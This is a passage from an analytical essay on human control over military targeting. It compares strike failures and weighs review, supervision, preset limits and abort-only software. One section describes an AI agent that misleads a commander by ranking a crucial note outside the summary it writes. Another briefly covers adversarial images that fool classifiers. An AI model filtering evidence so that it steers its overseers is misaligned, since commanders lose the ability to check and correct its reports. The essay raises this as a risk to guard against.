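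| Kunduz, 2015 | 68 minutes of watching | Voice radio worked, data link failed | A city at night | The ground commander, with the aircrew's consent | A vague description and Afghan reports | Nobody compared the aim point with the intended coordinates |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Seconds to hours per target | No reported failure | A dense city | Intelligence officers and commanders | Scores, phone data and permitted civilian deaths | Thin checks in some units, high limits on civilian deaths |
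| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | None after launch | No link to the drone | A petrol station beside apartments | The Russians who launched it | Recognition software on board | The drone missed, and nobody could call it off |
| Minab, 2026 | Months for the file, unknown for the last look | An analyst's note sat in an unconnected tool | A school beside a naval base | American commanders, not publicly named | An old database label, ranked in Maven | Nobody corrected the label |

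People decided to use force in every row, even at Zaporizhzhia, where software picked the object. In several rows, someone in the same force had a fact that could have stopped the attack. The airliner's altitude was on displays a few feet from the captain, the hospital's coordinates were in an email that had not reached the gunship, and an analyst had noticed the changes at the school in 2019. The people who approved these attacks had mostly seen the same information as the people who proposed them.

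Decision-makers had anywhere from seconds to months, and those with the most time did no better than the rest. Extra time helped only when someone used it to consult a new source. But an officer who rightly refuses a strike seldom prompts an inquiry, and all six cases are failures, so we can't tell from them how often any arrangement works.

### Control spread over many people

Even a routine strike doesn't have one moment of decision. Merel Ekelhof, whose research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people who work in or around targeting, described such a strike on the ICRC's blog. An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Staff hand over a folder with the target's description and coordinates, an aim point, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended weapon and a weather forecast. The pilot flies within range, never sees the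 compound, and presses the release switch when the computer suggests it. The bomb then steers itself by satellite. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence on the target or assess it legally, because others have already done both.

Ekelhof would ask whether the armed force as a whole controls the critical decisions, and she thinks it is a mistake to ask whether an individual pilot controls the weapon. Several people make the critical decisions at different times, and some of those decisions come before anyone has chosen a weapon. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) brought this argument into the academic debate on "meaningful human control", a phrase that has wide support but no agreed meaning.

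Minab fits her description well. Whoever launched the missiles presumably had no better view of the school than her pilot had of the compound, so a stricter rule for the launch crew would have changed nothing. Shared control needs a named person for each check, who knows that nobody else is doing it, so that people don't assume somebody else has checked the target.

### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much, such as how many bystanders' lives a commander will risk to kill him. They argue that as machines make prediction easier, human judgment becomes more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises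 the demand for butter.

Whether to automate a task then depends on how good the data are and how easily people can state their judgment beforehand.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment that people can define beforehand | Machines do well (logistics) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People do better (strategy and command) |

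One commander's decision can govern a thousand attacks if people can define the judgment beforehand, and authority then moves to the top. But people lower down have to make the judgment each time if it depends on local detail.

Patriot could move from the top left of this table to the top right without anyone changing its settings. The goal of shooting down hostile missiles stayed the same, but the data were good for a ballistic missile and poor for a Tornado with a broken transponder. Minab shows a limit of the scheme, because Central Command's staff could easily have believed that their data were plentiful. They had a file on the site, several earlier reviews and a program that combined more than 150 sources. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) warn in *Prediction and Judgment* that good data and clear judgment may both be missing in war, but it is harder to notice in time that they are missing.

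### Approval for each attack

The British campaign group Article 36 is the best-known advocate of human control over individual attacks. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit it with making the idea central to the debate on autonomous weapons.

The best argument for having a person approve each attack is that they can react to something nobody thought to write into the criteria, such as a school bus pulling up beside the target. Individual approval also limits the danger from a misread file to one building, whereas a badly chosen threshold endangers everyone who scores above it.

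Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, similarly distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. He spoke to Task & Purpose for its article *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

People formally approved the targets in Kunduz, Gaza and Minab, so approval alone is weak protection. Article 36 says a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not exercising control. It is hard to decide how much awareness to require. Just Security points out that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to fire at an enemy beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors, and still count as having meaningful control. That is reasonable where only military aircraft are flying, but Flight 655 shows that a radar contact is much weaker evidence of an enemy when airliners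 use the same airspace.

Armies' objection that they can't examine every target properly at the speed of a modern air campaign is much weaker than it sounds for planned targets. According to a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, American forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. If one person needed an hour to check each target against separate sources, the work would take 2,000 hours. That would require about 21 people on duty around the clock, or 63 people across three shifts, and a large military could find that many if it considered the work important.

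### A supervisor with a veto

One supervisor who only has to step in when something looks wrong can watch many attacks and save their attention for the unusual ones. This may be the only practical form of human control against ten incoming missiles. Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay from the US National Defense University, that such supervision keeps both the machine's speed and the human power to intervene.

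ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), a Washington advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that this supervision fails in practice. Its main example is the Patriot battery that killed the American F/A-18 pilot. After the loss of the Tornado, the army had put launchers on standby as a safeguard, but the officer who took them off standby either did not know or did not remember that the system would then fire automatically. When a supervisor misunderstands a safeguard, it may be worse than having none, because other people rely on it.

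ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with a waiver for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, to argue that people can't grasp a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after seven. But a supervisor may need to find out something that isn't on the screen, whereas a driver mostly has to understand what is visible on the road.

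Five seconds to decide would have made little difference in the six cases. The Israeli officer who approved targets already took 20 seconds, and nobody could have used the time at Zaporizhzhia because the drone had no link. ARI writes that the Tornado's operator had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew lacked information more than time. ARI accepts that time is only a precondition and also calls for training, better displays and certification before the military buys a system.

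### Limits set before launch

A commander can choose the place, period and type of target in advance, and let a weapon attack within those limits. Filler defends this arrangement most fully, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. He argues that the commander has delegated the execution but kept the responsibility. He compares the commander to a navy captain who is asleep when the ship collides with another. The navy still holds the captain responsible, because a captain has to build a crew that acts well without constant supervision.

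Unlike a supervisor, the commander has time before the battle to consult lawyers, look at maps and argue, and the limits the commander sets still apply after the radio fails. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point also places human control in the commander's informed decision to use an autonomous weapon, and says the law of war already requires commanders to gather the relevant information.

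The arrangement depends on how well people set the limits, and in several of the cases they set them badly. Standing orders treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy, Patriot's threat criteria also fitted a descending friendly jet, and the Israeli order of 7 October 2023 allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. A commander's mistake in setting a limit is repeated in every attack the limit allows, unlike an officer's mistake in approving a single target.

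Filler's standard would rule out some of these uses. He holds that nobody may ethically or lawfully use a system whose behaviour they can't reliably understand in that setting, and that a simple, predictable weapon can be preferable to a more sophisticated one. For a drone hunting rocket crews over a city, an instruction to attack truck-mounted launchers within a given square kilometre for the next 20 minutes might meet this standard if the software has proved reliable on such launchers. An instruction to attack white vans would not, because what makes a van a lawful target is inside it. The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge of who is in the area becomes more outdated the longer the drone flies.

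Filler also warns against assuming that refusing to use an AI tool is the safe choice. A commander who rejects a more precise AI tool in favour of a familiar but less discriminating method may kill civilians who would otherwise have lived.

### The soldier on the spot

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and the platoon hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

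Despite that mistake, Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, wants a human to keep the lethal decision in close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to judge intent from behaviour and context. He thinks more data will not give software that ability, though he thinks software could have helped him in 2009 by pointing out contradictions between his sources.

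Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect junior soldiers to carry more of the burden, because local judgment is the hardest kind to write down beforehand. They think these soldiers will have to see what the software predicts, assess whether its data are reliable, and adapt the system when the situation changes.

Being near the target helps only if it brings better information. The ground commander in Kunduz was close to his intended target but could not see it, and he and the aircrew each deferred to the other. The captain of the USS Sides, miles from the Vincennes, judged the airliner correctly, partly because he knew its altitude. Authority should therefore go to the person with the best information about the target, who may not be the closest.

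Soldiers on the spot can also be the danger. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley massacred Vietnamese villagers. Another American on the scene, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson, intervened by landing between the soldiers and the villagers.

### When the machine decides

Conduct like Calley's is one argument for taking people out of the decision. The roboticist Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

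A machine feels no anger or fear. Arkin adds that it can quickly combine information from many sources and may carry better sensors, such as radar that works through walls. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report their violations. His best point is that an uncrewed machine doesn't have to protect itself, so when a target is uncertain it can hold its fire and let the enemy shoot first, at the risk of losing a robot rather than a soldier.

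This advantage disappears when the machine is guarding people. The Vincennes had a crew aboard and the Patriot battery was defending a base, so holding fire could have gotten people killed.

Arkin also mentions the Vincennes, whose crew he thinks distorted the evidence to fit the attack they expected. A program would have read the altitude correctly. But Admiral Crowe thought the contact justified firing even without the crew's errors, so a program built on his criteria would also have shot down the airliner. Engineers can also build their own expectations into a program, as they did with the Patriot software.

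The survey mostly concerns deliberate mistreatment, while the mistakes in the six cases were largely about facts. According to Lawfare, a study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. A machine that identified people better than soldiers do could prevent many such incidents. But Arkin lists telling fighters from civilians among the problems researchers still had to solve, along with turning the law into rules a machine can apply and making clear who is responsible for the machine. His argument supports a research programme, but it would support deployment only after somebody had measured the improvement.

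Filler objects instead that such machines would be consistent but not moral, since they neither seek revenge nor recognise mercy. This is persuasive when the target is a wounded man trying to surrender in a way nobody programmed the machine to recognise, but it matters less when the target is a missile.

The practical case for machine decisions is strongest when an enemy has cut the radio link. ARI concedes that autonomy can then keep a weapon on its mission when it would otherwise become useless. But it adds that nobody can correct an error in these conditions, and that software may fail in a new place without any sign of trouble. Maven's image recognition was trained on scenes from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use for watching refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until its developers added satellite images of that country.

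### Software that can only stop a strike

Software can also have authority to stop attacks but not to start them. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose weapons that receive their targets from people but abort if they unexpectedly detect a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender. They contrast this with the "ethical governor" in Arkin's designs, which would assess whether each proposed attack was permissible, including whether the civilian harm was proportionate. Recognising a red cross is much easier than weighing proportionality.

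This kind of software also makes less dangerous mistakes. If it stops a valid attack on a depot, the army can usually try again, while a program that selects the wrong target kills people. The advantage shrinks when troops under fire need the attack immediately.

Fighters might paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this already violates the law, that the Red Cross could help identify false emblems, and that the weapon would react only to a protected object its operators had not expected. Staff who knew about the false emblem could take it into account.

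Someone might also alter an emblem so that software misses it. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs and an image classifier labelled every one a speed-limit sign. Another team tested altered signs with a program that first located the sign in the whole scene, and the program recognised them every time. Galliott and Scholz think an alteration that works at every angle, distance and light level is unlikely, but they call for more research.

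The value of such a check varies greatly between the cases. In Kunduz, a weapon loaded with the hospital's coordinates could have aborted the strike, but one that only checked for a red cross would have found none. Even a painted cross might have been hard to detect. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) notes that battlefield sensors often work in infrared, which makes coloured symbols less visible. It also suggests software that warns operators when the vehicle on screen is no longer the one they were tracking, which would help with a white van that goes under a flyover. The Minab school had no emblem, so only a corrected list or a comparison with newer information could have saved it. In Gaza, a bomb's camera could not have shown that the man in an apartment was a civil servant.

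Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published after Minab, argues that training data for targeting programs seem to omit protected emblems or treat them as background. Armies have apparently not prepared their software even to recognise these emblems, which is the easy part. The article also warns that aid convoys can resemble military ones because they use armoured vehicles, radios and guarded compounds. It proposes a pass-or-fail test before deployment, in which a program must not recommend a strike where a protected emblem is present. It would also require commanders to certify that the system has been validated for local aid groups and civilian conditions.

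Armies would still have to decide whether people may overrule the software. War on the Rocks' *Military AI* imagines a drone over a future My Lai and distinguishes a coach, which soldiers can ignore, from an enforcer, which they can't. A drone that lets soldiers carry on but reports to headquarters that they ignored it falls in between. That seems a sensible setting for most planned strikes, because an officer with a good reason to continue can do so but has to state it. For a hospital on the no-strike list, the software could block the attack until a senior commander authorizes it.

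The check can also make people careless, as Central Command's staff showed when they expected Maven to warn them about old data. The screen would have to show what the software had checked, when, and against which list.

### Who selects the evidence

All these arrangements assume that the person in charge can see the relevant facts, but software increasingly selects which facts that person sees. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps by itself, can search databases, pick out what looks important and write the summary a commander reads. The commander can reject the agent's recommendation but can't question a report that the agent left out of the summary.

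Suppose an agent finds 400 records about a building and shows the commander eight, of which seven suggest a command post. The case looks strong, but the other 392 might include a note that the building is now a school. The agent can mislead the commander without inventing anything if it ranks that note ninth or lower.

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap". In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan argues that AI also affects which options look credible and how long people have to consider them, so their judgment can become a matter of procedure. Annett describes the same power as a weapon, because a force can steer its opponent's choices by filtering information and arranging options. Software that arranges options for a force's own commanders could steer them too, without anyone intending it.

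Staffs have always selected what generals see, so the problem is older than AI. But a general can ask a colonel what was left out, and two colonels with different habits will leave out different things. If all headquarters use the same agent, they may all miss the same note.

War on the Rocks suggests using AI against this danger, as a "red team" that continually challenges proposed targets on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It could assess whether a strike is wise as well as lawful. In the article's example, an enemy commander who is a lawful target is also taking part in secret ceasefire talks. A red team would help with Minab-type errors only if it searched other sources, because a second program using the same database would have found the same naval base. Investigators would also need a record of everything the agent found and discarded, since they couldn't spot an omission from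 the summary alone.

### What a review costs

Human review prevents some wrong strikes, but it also stops or delays some right ones. A simple model, which is purely illustrative, shows when it is worth having. Of all proposed targets, a share *e* is wrong. Review catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. It mistakenly rejects a share *r* of the right ones, and a further share *d* of the remaining right ones escapes during the delay. If *H* is the harm done by a wrong strike and *M* the value of a right one, review pays when

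*ecH* > (1 − *e*)[1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)]*M*

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the military value it loses. Suppose there are 1,000 proposed targets, of which 100 are wrong (*e* = 0.1). With *c* = 0.5, reviewers catch 50 of the wrong ones. With *r* = 0.05, they also reject 45 of the 900 correct targets, and with *d* = 0.2, 171 of the remaining 855 get away. The army loses 216 correct strikes to prevent 50 wrong ones, so review is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If hurried reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, they prevent ten wrong strikes for the same 216 lost, and the threshold rises to 21.6.

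| Wrong targets (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Right targets lost to delay (*d*) | Review pays if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 4.3*M* |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 21.6*M* |
| 10% | 50% | None | 0.9*M* |
| 10% | 10% | None | 4.5*M* |
| 1% | 50% | 20% | 47.5*M* |

(All rows assume that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the right targets.)

Replacing a rubber-stamp review with one that has an even chance of catching an error cuts the ratio by four fifths. Whether the target can leave also matters a great deal. A building will still be there tomorrow, so the attacker loses little by checking it first, which is the strongest argument for a second look at a site like Minab. The last row shows why officers may resent reviews when the targeting is very accurate.

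The model leaves out the benefit that delay also gives wrong targets time to leave. If a fifth of the wrong targets that reviewers fail to catch drive away before the strike, the first two ratios fall to 3.6 and 7.7.

Nobody has published reliable values for these quantities in a real war. An army could estimate *c* by slipping files with known errors into the queue, as airport security does with images of fake weapons. The error rate is harder to estimate. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* disputes the idea that a weapon's reliability is a simple, easily derived measure. The same program may be wrong about one target in 100 in a desert and one in five in a city.

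A commander may not use this sum to decide whether to respect distinction, the rule that attackers may aim only at military targets. The rule applies to each attack separately. A commander who believes that one of the ten buildings on a list is a school may not bomb it, even if the other nine are valuable barracks. A commander who is in doubt about a home may not simply subtract 10% from the value of the strike, because the law presumes that the building is civilian. Proportionality does involve weighing civilian harm against military advantage, but only the incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target.

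The law accepts that mistakes will happen, because it requires attackers to do what is feasible and doesn't demand certainty. A commander can therefore use the model to choose between lawful ways of organising a review, such as adding a second analyst or buying a faster display. But finding that *H* is only three times *M* doesn't justify skipping a feasible check. Somebody would also have to set a value for *H*, and no program can predict how much a child's death should count.

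### Matching authority to conditions

Annett recommends that authority move between people and machines as speed, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. The cases support that but also suggest adding the surroundings to her list of factors and deciding before the fighting starts how authority will move.

| Time | Communications | Surroundings | Arrangement that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
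| Hours or more | Working | Any, but above all a city | A person approves each attack after someone else has checked the target from separate sources, and software can stop it |
| Minutes | Working | Civilians or friendly forces nearby | The person with the best information decides, and someone with different information can veto |
| Seconds | Working or lost | Incoming missiles, with other aircraft kept away | The machine fires within narrow limits, and a supervisor can switch it off |
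| Seconds left in an attack | Lost after a pilot chose the target | An open front line | The drone finishes the attack |
| Seconds left in an attack | Lost after a pilot chose the target | A town | The drone breaks off |
| Hours before launch | None expected in flight | A fixed target far away | Planners choose the exact object and set a time after which the approval lapses |
| Hours before launch | None expected in flight | Moving targets with few civilians near | The commander sets narrow limits of place, time and target type |
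| Hours before launch | None expected in flight | Moving targets among civilians | No attack until a person can see the target |

The second row is the hardest to apply. The captain of the Vincennes could not simply wait for better information, because a real F-14 might have attacked his ship. If nobody can supply a second source in time, the commander still has to choose. A commander not under threat should then hold fire, as the gunship crew over Kunduz could have done. One defending a ship may lawfully shoot on less evidence, which is a reason to arrange access to a second source before sailing.

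The third row depends on someone keeping other aircraft away. A battery that fires by itself is safe for friendly pilots only while its firing criteria are narrow and the pilots' routes avoid it. If planners can't ensure both, the battery belongs in the second row for everything slower than a ballistic missile, even if a few cruise missiles get through as a result.

Jamming a drone's signal should not leave software to choose the target. The commander can also set different rules for a lost link along a single flight, so that the drone finishes an attack over fields but breaks off at the edge of a village. Somebody has to mark that edge on a map beforehand, because nobody can change it once the drone has lost its signal.
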